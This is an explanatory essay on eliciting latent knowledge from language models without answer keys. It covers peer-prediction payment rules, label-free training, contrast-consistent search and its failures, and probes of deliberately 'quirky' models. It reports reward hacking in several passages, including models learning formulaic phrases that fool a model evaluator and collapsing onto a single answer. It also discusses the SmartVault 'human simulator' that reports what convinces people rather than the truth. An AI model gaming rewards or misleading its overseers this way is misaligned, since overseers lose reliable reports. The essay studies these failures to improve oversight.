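Training makes some features easier for a language model to use than others, even though the model doesn't get tired of reading. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the right label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input). They built datasets in which one feature predicted the label 90% of the time and another did so less often but was more available, for example because it had a larger scale in the input. When the difference in availability was large enough, networks relied on the less predictive feature more than an ideal classifier would, and could even prefer it to the more predictive one.

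Deeper networks had a stronger bias, while purely linear ones had very little. In a version with images, a standard vision network relied too heavily on the colour of a large circle when the colour of a smaller square predicted the label better. These networks were trained on labels that both features helped to predict. A peer-prediction reward could give an available feature a further advantage, because the peers' reports may also depend on it.

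Using more questions can also favour a shared pattern. In majority-vote training, a common form of label-free training, developers sample several answers to each problem, treat the most common answer as correct, and reward the samples that match it. This often helps at first, but long training can end in reward hacking, where the reward keeps rising while real performance falls. In extreme cases, the model gives the same answer to every problem. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He et al., 2026) found that majority-vote training collapsed sooner with 16 or more samples per problem, and that it was stable with up to 128 training problems but consistently ended in reward hacking with 512 or more.

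Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains the effect of the number of problems with a simple model. Each of N problems has two possible answers, + and −, and z is the log-odds that the model answers + to a given problem. Part of z belongs to that problem alone, and part comes from a parameter that all the problems share, such as a general preference for +. On average, z then changes at the rate

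(η / N) · F(z) + η · λ² · (average of F over all problems),

where η is the step size and λ is how strongly each answer depends on the shared parameter. F is the average push that a problem gets from its own majority vote. With three samples per problem it equals p(1 − p)(2p − 1), where p is the probability of answering +.

As N grows, the first term shrinks because each problem supplies only a small part of the training signal, but the second doesn't because every problem contributes to the shared parameter. If half the problems lean each way, the average of F starts at zero, but random sampling soon tips it slightly to one side. The imbalance grows while the model is still unsure (p between about 21% and 79%). With few problems, the model becomes confident of its answer to each one before the imbalance can matter, whereas with many, the shared preference has time to dominate. By Ding's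 formula, if λ is 0.1 and the model starts 62% sure of its preferred answer to each problem, collapse sets in at about 500 problems.

Ding also trained a small Transformer, the type of network used in current language models. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. So a shared pattern can be easier to learn than the right answers, because every training problem strengthens it.

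A model that always answers + is like a grader who always says "good", rather than one who follows the typeface, so a designer could try to discourage it by rewarding variety. Ding added a bonus for using both answers equally often across a batch. This stopped the Transformer from collapsing onto a single answer, but training then moved towards another shared pattern that was also unrelated to the task, and accuracy still fell. Subtracting chance agreement in peer grading has the same weakness, because graders can still agree by following the typeface.

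### A few true answers in label-free training

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) tested whether occasional true answers could prevent reward hacking. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with four billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The same model acted as evaluator. Its prompt contained the problem, the solution and the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes".

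Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly as high as with training on the correct answers. When training continued much longer, the reward kept rising but accuracy fell sharply. The solutions became formulaic, repeating the final answer or asserting that it was the only logical conclusion, and the evaluator accepted them. Adding three other models as evaluators and averaging the verdicts smoothed the reward but did not prevent the decline, because the model learned phrases that most of the evaluators accepted.

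The researchers then included the correct answer in some of the evaluator's prompts. Accuracy stayed stable when 10% of the prompts included the answer and fell slightly when only 1% did.

These rates are far below the 68% in the grading example. That figure is the rate at which honest grading earns as much as following a cue that everyone already follows, whereas this model began training without the formulaic phrases and had to discover them. The form of the reward may also matter. A solution that the evaluator accepts with 99% probability has a reward of −0.01, but if the evaluator detects that the answer is wrong and gives "Yes" a probability of 0.1%, the reward is −6.9. Such a large penalty on a rare check works much like higher pay for checked essays. Rentschler and Roberts did not test this explanation. They suggest that the true answers anchor the evaluator's standard of correctness.

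A few true answers help less when the reward comes from a majority vote. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics and replaced some of the wrong majority answers with true ones. Training still collapsed when they chose which problems to correct at random or by how the model's answers were distributed. It improved most when they chose the problems where the true answer would change the training signal most.

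To measure that change, they compare each response's advantage under the majority answer with its advantage under the true one. The advantage is the number of standard deviations by which a response's reward lies above or below the group's average. Suppose five of eight responses give the same wrong answer. If the other three are correct, scoring against the true answer reverses every advantage, and the distance between the two sets of advantages is 5.7. If none of the eight is correct, they all get the same reward under the true answer, and the distance is only 2.8. In that case, the correction stops rewarding the wrong answer, but there is no correct response to reinforce.

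Calculating this distance requires the true answer, so Wang and colleagues trained classifiers to estimate the distance beforehand. With true answers for 20% of the problems, their method outperformed majority-vote training and came much closer to the performance of training with all the true answers. The improvement does not come only from the true answers, because the method also discards problems where the majority answer looks unreliable and a true answer would help little.

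Giving every response to an unlabelled problem the same reward is the direct counterpart of paying a fixed amount for unchecked essays. No response then has an advantage over the others, so only the labelled problems affect training. Wang and colleagues tried this with the problems they had selected using the true answers, and performance still improved strongly.

Students, unlike models in training, respond to the possibility of a check. A grader who knows that the teaching assistant will mark 11% of the essays, but not which ones, has a reason to read them all. Training changes a model only through the rewards it actually receives, and rewarding a true answer to one problem improves its answers to others only if the model generalises. In both studies, the correct answer to every problem was known and checks could be placed anywhere. But when some questions are beyond human ability, trusted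 answers exist only for the easier ones. A model that can recognise those is like a grader who knows which essays the assistant will mark and so has no reason to read the rest.

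## Paying only for what the easy cue does not explain

Maine is the US state closest to Africa, but most people would guess Florida. Kong and Schoenebeck (2018) use this question in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* to show how paying for agreement suppresses expertise. If 80% of respondents say Florida and 5% say Maine, an expert who earns one unit for matching a random peer can expect 0.80 units for answering Florida and 0.05 for answering Maine.

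Their solution relies on an asymmetry. Someone who knows that the answer is Maine also knows that most people will say Florida, but those who guess Florida don't know what the experts will say. Kong and Schoenebeck therefore assume that respondents who have more expertise or make more effort know what the others believe. An expert can report both answers, and the designer can pay her for the information "Maine" adds once "Florida" is known. The surprisingly popular rule exploits a similar asymmetry in the Philadelphia question, but it doesn't account for effort.

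They use this assumption to build a hierarchy of signals. Each signal comes from a method, such as glancing at an essay's length, checking its grammar or reading it for quality. One method ranks above another if carrying it out requires carrying out the other. A grader who reads for quality also notices the grammar and length without extra effort, so she can report all three.

### Comparing essays that share the cue

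In the running example, a designer who suspects that graders are following the typeface can restrict Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule to comparing essays in the same typeface. Honest graders still agree on 68% of shared essays and 50% of different ones, so they still earn 0.18. Graders who follow the typeface now agree on every pair of different essays as well as on every shared essay, so they earn 1 − 1 = 0.

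The general form of this idea is conditional mutual information,

I(X; Y | Z) = Σ p(z) · I(X; Y | Z = z),

which is the information that X and Y share among cases with the same Z, averaged over the values of Z. Gao and colleagues' impossibility theorems don't rule out this repair, because the designer now uses something besides the unlabelled reports, namely which signal is the unwanted one.

The designer may misread the cue. Suppose the cue is an essay's tone, which she and the graders each judge independently with 80% accuracy. Among essays that she puts in the same category, graders who follow the tone agree 68% of the time when they grade the same essay and 56% of the time when they grade different ones. They earn the difference, about 0.12, which is still less than honest graders earn. For any yes-or-no cue that is present half the time and that the designer reads as accurately as the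 graders do, graders who follow it earn at most 0.125.

### Length, writing and quality

Kong and Schoenebeck's main example has ten graders and a partly informative cue, the quality of the writing. Half the essays are good and half are well written, and the two properties match in 80% of essays. Length is unrelated to either. Graders always judge length correctly, judge the writing correctly 90% of the time and judge the essay's quality correctly 70% of the time.

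The table shows how much information a grader shares with a peer, in nats, units based on natural logarithms (one bit is 0.6931 nats).

| What the grader has observed | About the peer's length signal | About the peer's writing signal, given length | About the peer's quality signal, given both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.6931 | 0 | 0 | 0.6931 |
| Length and writing | 0.6931 | 0.2218 | 0.0041 | 0.9190 |
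| Length, writing and quality | 0.6931 | 0.2259 | 0.0115 | 0.9305 |

If the designer pays for the total, a grader who never considers quality gets about 99% of the full amount, and one who only glances at the length gets 74%. Kong and Schoenebeck instead pay for each column separately, with its own weight. A grader receives

Σ α(m) · I(her reports; peer's signal m | peer's signals below m),

where the sum runs over the levels m and α(m) is the weight on each.

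Two of the ten graders need 1, 2 and 5 units of effort to reach the three levels (length, writing and quality), and the other eight need 1, 4 and 10. Kong and Schoenebeck calculate the cheapest weights that make careful grading worthwhile for the first two. The weight is almost zero on length, 0.5562 on writing and about 424 on quality. Careful grading pays 5 units, which just covers the effort. Stopping at the writing pays 1.86 for 2 units of effort, and reporting only the length pays almost nothing. The other eight graders do best by not working, so the designer pays about 10 units in total.

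Equal weights would require much larger payments. Reading for quality takes 3 more units of effort than checking the writing but adds only 0.0115 nats to the total, so the common weight would have to be about 261. Each careful grader would then receive about 243 units.

### What the theorem guarantees

Kong and Schoenebeck apply the data-processing inequality at each level to prove that a respondent maximises her pay by honestly reporting all the signals she has, whatever the others do. They also prove a result about effort: if everyone else chooses the level that best suits their own costs and reports honestly, a respondent does best to do the same. This second result requires weights high enough for at least two respondents to find the highest level worthwhile, so that each has a peer to compare with.

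This payment rule still allows worse equilibria. If the other graders report only length, the designer has no quality reports to compare, and careful reading earns nothing extra. But because length has almost no weight in the payment, graders no longer profit from all reporting it.

The payment formula uses probabilities that the designer can't observe, so Kong and Schoenebeck give three versions that she could run.

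| Version | Questions needed | Does the designer know the hierarchy? | Main further assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few questions | At least two per respondent | Yes | Questions are similar. Signals at each level are positively correlated. A respondent's signal at one level contains all she knows about a peer's signal at that level. |
| Learned hierarchy | Infinitely many, in the analysis | No, she infers it from the reports | Questions are similar. Two signals of the same kind share more information than two of different kinds. |
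| One question | One | Yes | Respondents have a common prior and also give forecasts. Different signals lead to different beliefs. |

The essay example does not quite fit either version for several questions. A grader's impression of quality slightly improves her prediction of a peer's writing signal (0.2259 against 0.2218), which the version for few questions rules out. Honest marks still earn the most in this example.

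The learned hierarchy has a more serious problem. Two graders' impressions of quality match on 58% of essays, but one grader's impression of quality matches another's of the writing on 59.6%. A method that sorts reports by how much information they share may therefore fail to separate quality from writing. Honest reporting would remain optimal, as Kong and Schoenebeck prove, but the designer might put the large weight on the wrong signal.

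### Whether the better informed can predict the rest

The 2018 paper has no experiments. *Eliciting Thinking Hierarchy without a Prior* (Kong, Li and colleagues, 2021) tested the central assumption on people, using 152 questions about mathematics, the board game Go, general knowledge and the pronunciation of Chinese characters. Respondents gave their own answer and said what they thought others would answer. One question asked how many times a circle turns as it rolls once around a circle three times its radius. The correct answer, four, was given by 16 people, while 134 said three.

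The researchers' algorithm ranks the answers so that, as far as possible, people who give a higher-ranked answer predict that others will give lower-ranked ones, and not the reverse. The top-ranked answer was correct on 134 of the 152 questions, and the most popular answer on 116.

The asymmetry is therefore real but incomplete. In a probability puzzle whose correct answer is 41%, people who answered correctly predicted the common mistake of 80% but not the rarer mistakes of 12% and 20%, which people who answered 80% did predict. Experts may know what people one level below them believe without knowing what everyone believes. The study also did not test the incentives, because the researchers paid a flat fee or, for Go, paid for accuracy.

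### The price of a small remainder

When easy cues explain nearly everything, the designer has to measure a very small quantity and pay a high rate for it. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) works out this trade-off for a scheme in which a language model predicts one review from another. The payment multiplier must be at least the extra cost of careful work divided by the information that work adds, and it also multiplies any error in the model's predictions. With a multiplier of 424, an error of 0.001 nats changes a grader's pay by 0.42 units.

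Estimating the information from a limited number of essays causes similar errors. Estimates of ordinary mutual information based on observed frequencies tend to be too high. With about 500 shared essays, a grader who enters random marks for writing and quality would seem to share about 0.0115 nats of information about quality with her peer, and would earn nearly 5 units without reading anything.

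Kong and Schoenebeck's version for small numbers of questions avoids this bias by counting agreements, as Dasgupta and Ghosh do, among essays with the same length and writing signals. But its payments are noisy. Before weighting, a grader earns about 0.062 per essay for honestly marking quality and 0.035 for entering her impression of the writing instead. The standard deviation of a single payment is about 0.7, so she would have to mark roughly 2,700 essays before the difference was twice the standard error of her average pay.

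A cue missing from the designer's list is a bigger danger, because the large weight that makes careful reading worthwhile also applies to that cue. Suppose graders in this example can also see the typeface, and all of them report it as their quality signal. Neither length nor writing explains it, so each grader earns 424 × 0.693, or about 294 units, compared with 5 for careful grading. Even with a cue they read correctly only 70% of the time, graders would each earn about 5.4 units. Kong and Schoenebeck recognise this problem, giving the example of graders who collude to report the third letter of the third word.

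### Holding an abstract fixed

For academic papers, the abstract gives the designer a good summary of what a lazy reviewer would know. Lu and colleagues took reviews of 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2020, a machine-learning conference, and used a language model to rewrite them in a standard format so that style mattered less. They then scored each review by the probability that a second model, given that review, assigned to another review of the same paper. In the conditional version, they also gave the second model the paper's abstract.

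In 500 comparisons, the researchers replaced a human review with one by GPT-4. The average score fell in both versions, but the fall was larger relative to the noise when the model had the abstract (0.36 standard deviations, against 0.14 without it). The differences were roughly normally distributed, which implies that the human review scored higher in about 64% of comparisons with the abstract and 56% without it. A 64% rate may be enough for an incentive that depends on averages, but it is a weak basis for judging any one review.

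The designer's choice of what to hold fixed can reverse the result. Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, used a similar score to compare human and model reviewers of 300 ICLR 2023 papers. Several large models outscored the average human when the score held only the abstract fixed. When it also held fixed a summary of the strengths and weaknesses that the papers' authors had stated, humans scored highest. The researchers suggest, plausibly, that models repeat the authors' own points, which human reviewers often leave out.

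The same study has better evidence that conditioning removes a shortcut. The researchers had a model write reviews from the abstract alone and substituted these for human reviews. A GPT-4o judge scored the substitutes 0.72 standard deviations higher than the originals. They were 0.19 lower on the information score, and 0.57 lower when that score was conditioned on the abstract.

### Holding a model's answers fixed

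People who label data for pay can copy their answers from a language model, so the model's answer is an easy cue. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) have the designer generate answers with a model, group the questions by those answers, and compare workers only within each group. The method works without the assumption that careful workers know what the easy cue is.

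They tested this on judgments of offensive comments and on preferences between pairs of chatbot answers. In the preference data, GPT-4's labels shared more information with human labels than two experts' labels shared with each other. When the researchers held a separate set of GPT-4 answers fixed, the experts' labels shared more with each other than GPT-4's labels shared with human labels. They then replaced some workers with simulated cheats, including some that copied GPT-4. The conditional score ranked a genuine worker above a cheat 85% of the time, compared with 70% for ordinary correlated agreement. On the three tasks with offensive comments, the improvement was only one or two percentage points.

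Conditioning reduced the correlation between copied answers but did not eliminate it, and often left much more of it when the designer and the cheat used different models. Zhang and colleagues prove that if two workers' easy cues remain at all correlated given the truth and the designer's sample, there is a situation in which both workers earn more by blending the easy cue with their honest signal. Their method is safer against workers who copy some answers than against workers who blend.

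It also treats human judgment as the standard. If models are more accurate than people, the agreement among human answers that the model's answers don't explain may come from a shared mistake, and the designer would be paying for that mistake.

### Holding a human's answer fixed

For latent knowledge, the roles are reversed. The easy cue is what a human would believe, and the designer wants to know what else the model has represented. She could try to hold a predicted human answer fixed and reward only the additional information that models' answers share. Nobody appears to have tested this on language models, so what follows is an inference from Kong and Schoenebeck's rule.

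Suppose the diamond is gone in 10% of the SmartVault cases where the footage would convince a human that it is safe. Two human simulators always answer "safe", so they agree as often on different cases as on the same case, and their reward is zero. Two direct reporters always agree on the same case and agree on different cases 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, so their reward is the difference, 0.18. The reward therefore favours the direct reporter, which ordinary training labels cannot do. This works only if the data include cases that fool people, though nobody has to know which ones. If the diamond is gone in only 1% of the cases, the direct reporters' reward falls to about 0.02.

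The prediction of the human's answer would have to be very accurate. If 10% of its "safe" predictions are wrong, two models that simulate the actual human perfectly also earn 0.18. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, compared six models with 391 people in the UK and found that none reproduced the people's initial opinions. In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026), the models' distributions of beliefs differed significantly from the human one in 10 of 12 tests. Predicting whether footage will convince someone may be easier than predicting opinions, and for a small set of cases the designer could ask real people. But if the models under training supply the predictions, copies that share weights could all learn to mispredict the human and so be paid for more of their agreement.

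Two related methods also use conditioning. Harris and colleagues train a model with oversight of varying quality, telling it how good the oversight is, and then ask it in use to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. This changes the model's input, not how its answers are scored. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) tests whether a model's actions contain information about an outcome beyond the probability it states. If they do, the stated probability does not fully capture the belief behind its choices. The test needs the true outcomes, so it cannot be used where nobody can check the answer.

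Even a perfect record of human beliefs would leave out cues that only the models share. If two reporters both answered according to whether the last digit of the video's timestamp is even, they would earn 0.50 in the SmartVault cases, compared with 0.18 for telling the truth.

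## Contrast-consistent search and the most prominent feature

Researchers can also work without an answer key by comparing a single model's internal states with one another. The best-known method of this kind is contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. CCS looks for latent knowledge by using the logical rule that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

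### How the method works

CCS starts with a set of yes-or-no questions and pairs each one with both answers. "Are cats mammals?" becomes "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One of the two texts is true, but nobody has to label which. The researchers run both through the language model and, at the end of each text, record its activations, the numbers the network computes internally.

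The two sets of activations differ because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and because one is true and the other false. CCS removes the first difference by subtracting the average activation of the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text's activation, and doing the same for the "No" texts.

A probe then turns each normalised activation φ into a probability that the text is true:

p = σ(θ · φ + b).

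Here θ is a direction in the space of activations, b is a constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Training changes only θ and b, not the language model. For each question, the loss is

[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}².

The first term measures consistency, since the two probabilities should add up to one. The second measures confidence and stops the probe from assigning a probability of 50% to everything.

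| p(yes) | p(no) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

After training, the probe's answer to a question is the average of p(yes) and 1 − p(no).

The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", because exchanging p(yes) and p(no) on every question leaves the loss unchanged, just as swapping labels leaves graders' pay unchanged. Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways against the correct answers and kept the better result. They add that conjunctions could in principle identify the "true" end without labelled answers. "A and B" can't be more probable than A alone, and a probe with true and false reversed would break that rule.

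### The results in 2022

Burns and colleagues tested six language models on ten datasets, which included film reviews, news topics and common-sense reasoning. The averages below exclude one model, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. Across the other five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after an adjustment that made each answer equally common. A probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%.

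CCS's accuracy also depended less on the wording of the question. Its standard deviation across wordings was 3.2 percentage points, compared with 6.1 for direct questions.

The result most relevant to the method's purpose came from a model called UnifiedQA. The researchers put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one, hoping that the model would imitate the mistakes. The accuracy of its direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. But correctly answered questions affected the model in much the same way, so this evidence is weaker than it looks. The unfamiliar format may have confused the model without prompting it to give answers that it represented internally as false.

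### A peer mechanism with one respondent

CCS resembles output agreement. It treats p(yes) and 1 − p(no) as two reports on the same question and penalises the difference between them, without using an answer key.

Normalisation serves a similar purpose to subtracting chance agreement. A probe that always answered "yes" would have zero loss if it gave every "Yes" text a probability of 1 and every "No" text a probability of 0. A linear probe can't do this after normalisation, because the average value of θ · φ is zero in both groups. b would therefore have to be positive to keep every "Yes" text above 50% and negative to keep every "No" text below it.

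It also has a similar drawback. Graders who judge essays honestly earn nothing under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule if every essay is good, and CCS has trouble when one answer is nearly always right. Suppose a model represents truth as +1 and falsehood as −1, and "yes" is correct for 90% of the questions. Subtracting the averages removes 64% of the variance along the truth direction. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* notes that all the original experiments used equal numbers of each answer, and shows that an imbalance can make the method fail. Balancing the questions requires knowing the answers, so it is a hidden form of supervision.

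Contrast-consistent search resembles peer prediction, but a probe has no incentives. Both reports come from one probe applied to one model, so there are no separate agents who could deviate alone, and agreement between the reports is not independent evidence. The result depends only on which of the many low-loss directions training finds.

### Why a perfect loss does not identify knowledge

Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to be consistent in this way. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved that every yes-or-no feature of a question can satisfy the same consistency condition.

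A probe can achieve zero loss by answering each question according to any rule h that assigns it 1 or 0, such as whether the question contains an even number of letters. If the probe outputs p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h, the consistency term is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The confidence term is also zero, because either h or 1 − h is zero.

Farquhar and colleagues' second theorem covers probes with imperfect losses. They start from any probe, choose some questions, and replace each probability p with 1 − p. A question with p(yes) = 0.9 and p(no) = 0.2 then has 0.1 and 0.8. This changes the probe's answer from "yes" to "no" but leaves the consistency term at 0.01. The original confidence term does change, because it depends only on how close the probabilities are to 0, not on how close they are to 1. They correct this bias by taking the smallest of p(yes), p(no), 1 − p(yes) and 1 − p(no), which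 leaves the whole loss unchanged.

Graders in a peer-prediction scheme can swap labels without losing pay only if they swap them on every question, whereas a probe can swap them on any one question without raising its loss. This is because the loss is computed separately for each question. With ten yes-or-no questions, all 1,024 possible sets of answers can have the same loss.

The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training finds them or that a linear probe can express them. A linear probe can fit almost any balanced set of answers to about 2,000 questions if the activations have 4,096 dimensions, but an arbitrary fit would not carry over to new questions. A feature can mislead CCS on new questions only if the model already represents it as a direction. The theorems therefore refute the argument that a low loss indicates knowledge, but they do not show how often CCS finds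 knowledge in practice.

### Random words and Alice's opinions

Farquhar and colleagues investigated this by adding features to the prompts and checking what the probes learned. They used three models, the largest being Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, and trained each probe from 50 random starting points. They also tested two standard methods that ignore consistency, applying both to the difference between the two activations in each pair. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which data vary most, and k-means divides data into clusters.

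In the first experiment, the questions were whether film reviews were positive or negative. Half of the texts, chosen at random, ended with the word "Banana" and the other half with "Shed". On Chinchilla, the accuracy of all three methods at judging the reviews fell to 50%, which is no better than chance. PCA, k-means and many of the CCS probes instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy.

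Both texts in a pair end with the same word, so a direction that represented only "Banana" would give them equal probabilities and break the consistency rule. But a model may also represent combinations of features. Suppose one direction is "on" when "positive" appears with "Banana" or "negative" appears with "Shed", and "off" otherwise. It has opposite values for the two texts in every pair, and its average is the same for "positive" and "negative" texts, so normalisation does not remove it. A probe that uses this direction will classify every review that ends in "Banana" as positive.

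The second experiment used an opinion as the distraction. The prompt described a character called Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, then said she thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. The probes mostly predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. As Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, this does not prove that the probes had found a representation of her beliefs. A feature that only tracked whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matched the last word of the text would give the same result.

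In the third experiment, the task was to choose the topic of a text. The prompt began with worked examples in which Alice answered correctly unless the topic was a company. It also included an explanation that she gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism, but it never included her opinion on the new text. When the new text was about a company, almost half of the CCS probes for Chinchilla gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given, though they did well on other topics. The probes differed only in their random starting points. PCA and k-means were mostly right.

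In the last of these experiments, the researchers changed only the instructions and added no distraction. They tested the methods on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The methods did poorly with a plain prompt and better with one that included an instruction to interpret questions literally and avoid myths, whether or not the prompt attributed the answers to a "Professor Smith". A method that read the model's knowledge should not depend on the prompt's wording in this way, and the theory does not indicate which prompt to use.

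The effects varied between models and datasets. A version of T5 trained to follow instructions was less affected by the random words, and Alice had to state her opinion several times before the probes followed it. When the task was to identify topics, the right answer was more prominent than "Banana" and "Shed" in Chinchilla's activations, and PCA and k-means found it. In the original T5, the unsupervised methods performed at chance on the same task. A probe trained on labels could solve it, so the information was in the activations but was not prominent enough for the unsupervised methods to find.

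### What the loss prefers

"Prominent" has a fairly exact meaning here: a feature is prominent if the activations vary a lot along its direction. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, show why CCS favours such features. Let u and v be the positions of a pair's two activations along some direction. After normalisation both have an average of zero, so the variance of their difference is

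E[u²] + E[v²] − 2 · E[u · v].

The first two terms are large when the positions are far from zero, which makes the probe confident. The last term adds to the variance when the positions have opposite signs, which makes the probe consistent. PCA finds the direction with the highest variance, so it looks for much the same thing as CCS without using any rule of logic. In the original experiments, PCA reached 70.1% accuracy, against 71.2% for CCS.

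Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, removed each part of the loss in turn, using Llama-2-7B and five datasets where CCS worked well. Accuracy was between 81% and 100% with only the confidence term, and between 60% and 70% with only the consistency term. The consistency term, which expresses the logic of negation, therefore contributed less than the confidence term, which pulls the probe towards prominent directions.

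They propose replacing the loss with a direct calculation. One version finds the direction θ of unit length that makes

Σ (θ · φ(yes)) · (θ · φ(no))

as negative as possible. It is about as accurate as CCS and doesn't depend on a random starting point. It also produces a ranked list of further directions, with a number for how strongly each one separates the pairs. If the first number is much larger than the others, the data probably isolate a single feature.

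CCS averaged only 59% accuracy on COPA, a dataset that asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event. The examples with the most extreme values along the first direction showed that it was tracking whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant. The second direction predicted the correct answer 70% of the time. Nobody had planted this confound, so it counters the objection that confounds like "Banana" don't occur in real data.

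### Are there only a few candidates?

COPA also offers some support for a reply Burns made in 2022. He accepted that a model may have several features that behave like truth, but expected them to be few. A researcher could then list them all and pick out the one that represents the model's own knowledge. Choosing among eight candidates would take only three bits of information. In COPA, the right candidate was second on the list.

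Farquhar and colleagues disagree, arguing that many features are as consistent under negation as the truth is. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet, and a coherent person's beliefs are consistent in this way. They expect further consistency requirements to exclude features like "Banana" but not the beliefs of simulated characters. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal have since developed a version of CCS that checks whether a model's representations stay consistent when a statement's polarity is reversed, and applied it to 16 models. By the same argument, passing this check would not show whose beliefs a probe has found.

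The number of candidates may matter less than the kind of information needed to choose between them. A handful of questions with known answers would rule out most features, including pleasantness in COPA, but not a feature that works like the human simulator. Burns suggested using questions too hard for people, on which a feature for human belief should give a probability close to 50% and the model's own belief should be confident. That could work where people know that they don't know the answer, but in the SmartVault the human watching the faked footage is confident and wrong.

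### Removing the other features

Laurito and colleagues try to remove prominent distractions before training the probe. Their method, cluster normalisation, has four steps:

1. Average the two activations in each pair.
2. Group the pairs whose averages are similar, using a standard clustering algorithm.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" and "No" activations separately within each group, and rescale.
4. Train CCS or a PCA probe on the result.

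Truth should cancel out in the first step, since one text in each pair is true and the other false. The random word doesn't cancel out because it is the same in both texts, so the groups form around it. Among the reviews that end in "Banana", the misleading combination is "on" for every "positive" text and "off" for every "negative" one. The third step removes this constant difference between the two halves. The approach is similar to comparing only essays in the same typeface, but without having to specify the typeface in advance.

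The table gives percentage accuracies for the model Mistral-7B. The last three rows use a set of true and false claims with the kinds of prompt that Farquhar and colleagues had compared.

| Test | CCS | CCS with clusters | PCA | PCA with clusters | Probe trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 53 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Alice's stated opinion | 56 | 77 | 68 | 69 | 85 |
| Claims, plain prompt | 66 | 65 | 66 | 66 | 81 |
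| Claims, "interpret literally" | 73 | 74 | 79 | 79 | 81 |
| Claims, "Professor Smith" | 76 | 76 | 79 | 79 | 81 |

Clustering helped a great deal with the random words but did not change the effect of the prompt. Laurito and colleagues say that clustering does not separate a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates. They also found weaker distractions than Farquhar and colleagues had. On Mistral-7B, only a few ordinary CCS probes followed Alice's stated opinion, and a follow-up to the experiment on her unstated opinions did not reproduce the original failure on any of three models.

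A distraction that is correlated with the truth would be harder to remove. If 90% of the reviews in one group are positive, subtracting the group's averages removes 64% of the variance along the truth direction, as with unbalanced questions. Human belief is this kind of distraction, because people are usually right. Suppose the clusters did separate out the SmartVault cases where a human would think the diamond was safe. If the diamond was missing in only 1% of those cases, subtracting the averages would remove about 96% of the variance along the truth direction, along with the human's opinion.

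### Probing models that give wrong answers

The most encouraging evidence for probes comes from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. The researchers made 96 models from eight base models and twelve datasets, and trained each to answer correctly when the name in the prompt was "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it was "Bob". In the addition problems, for instance, a model given the name "Bob" accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

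The hardest test resembles the SmartVault. The researchers trained probes only on Alice's questions from the easiest quarter of each dataset and tested them on Bob's questions from the hardest quarter. The truth and the model's output are the same on Alice's questions and differ only on Bob's, so a probe could learn to detect either one during training.

On Bob's hard questions, a probe trained on Bob's own answers scored a true statement above a false one 53% of the time. A probe trained on correct labels for Alice did so 87% of the time on her hard questions. The table shows how much of the gap between these two figures each probe closed.

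| Probe | Trained on | Correct labels it used | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on pairs | Alice's easy questions | All of them | 75% |
| CCS | Alice's easy questions | To decide which end means "true" | 54% |
| PCA | Alice's easy questions | To decide which end means "true" | 54% |
| CCS | All questions | To decide which end means "true" | 15% |
| PCA | All questions | To decide which end means "true" | 36% |

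When difficulty stayed the same and only the name changed, the best probe closed 89% of the gap. Probes in the middle layers usually tracked the truth, while those in later layers sometimes tracked what the model was about to output. The researchers therefore used the earliest layer whose probe did nearly as well as the best layer's probe on questions like those in the training data.

The successful probes thus had a good deal of supervision. The best one learned from correct labels. CCS and PCA also benefited when somebody chose cases where the model was known to be truthful. They did much worse when trained on all cases, which is how their inventors meant people to use them. Mallen and colleagues conclude that these methods gain nothing directly from working without labels. They do find it promising that CCS and PCA probes rarely switched to Bob's answers, so a probe that worked for Alice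 usually worked for Bob too.

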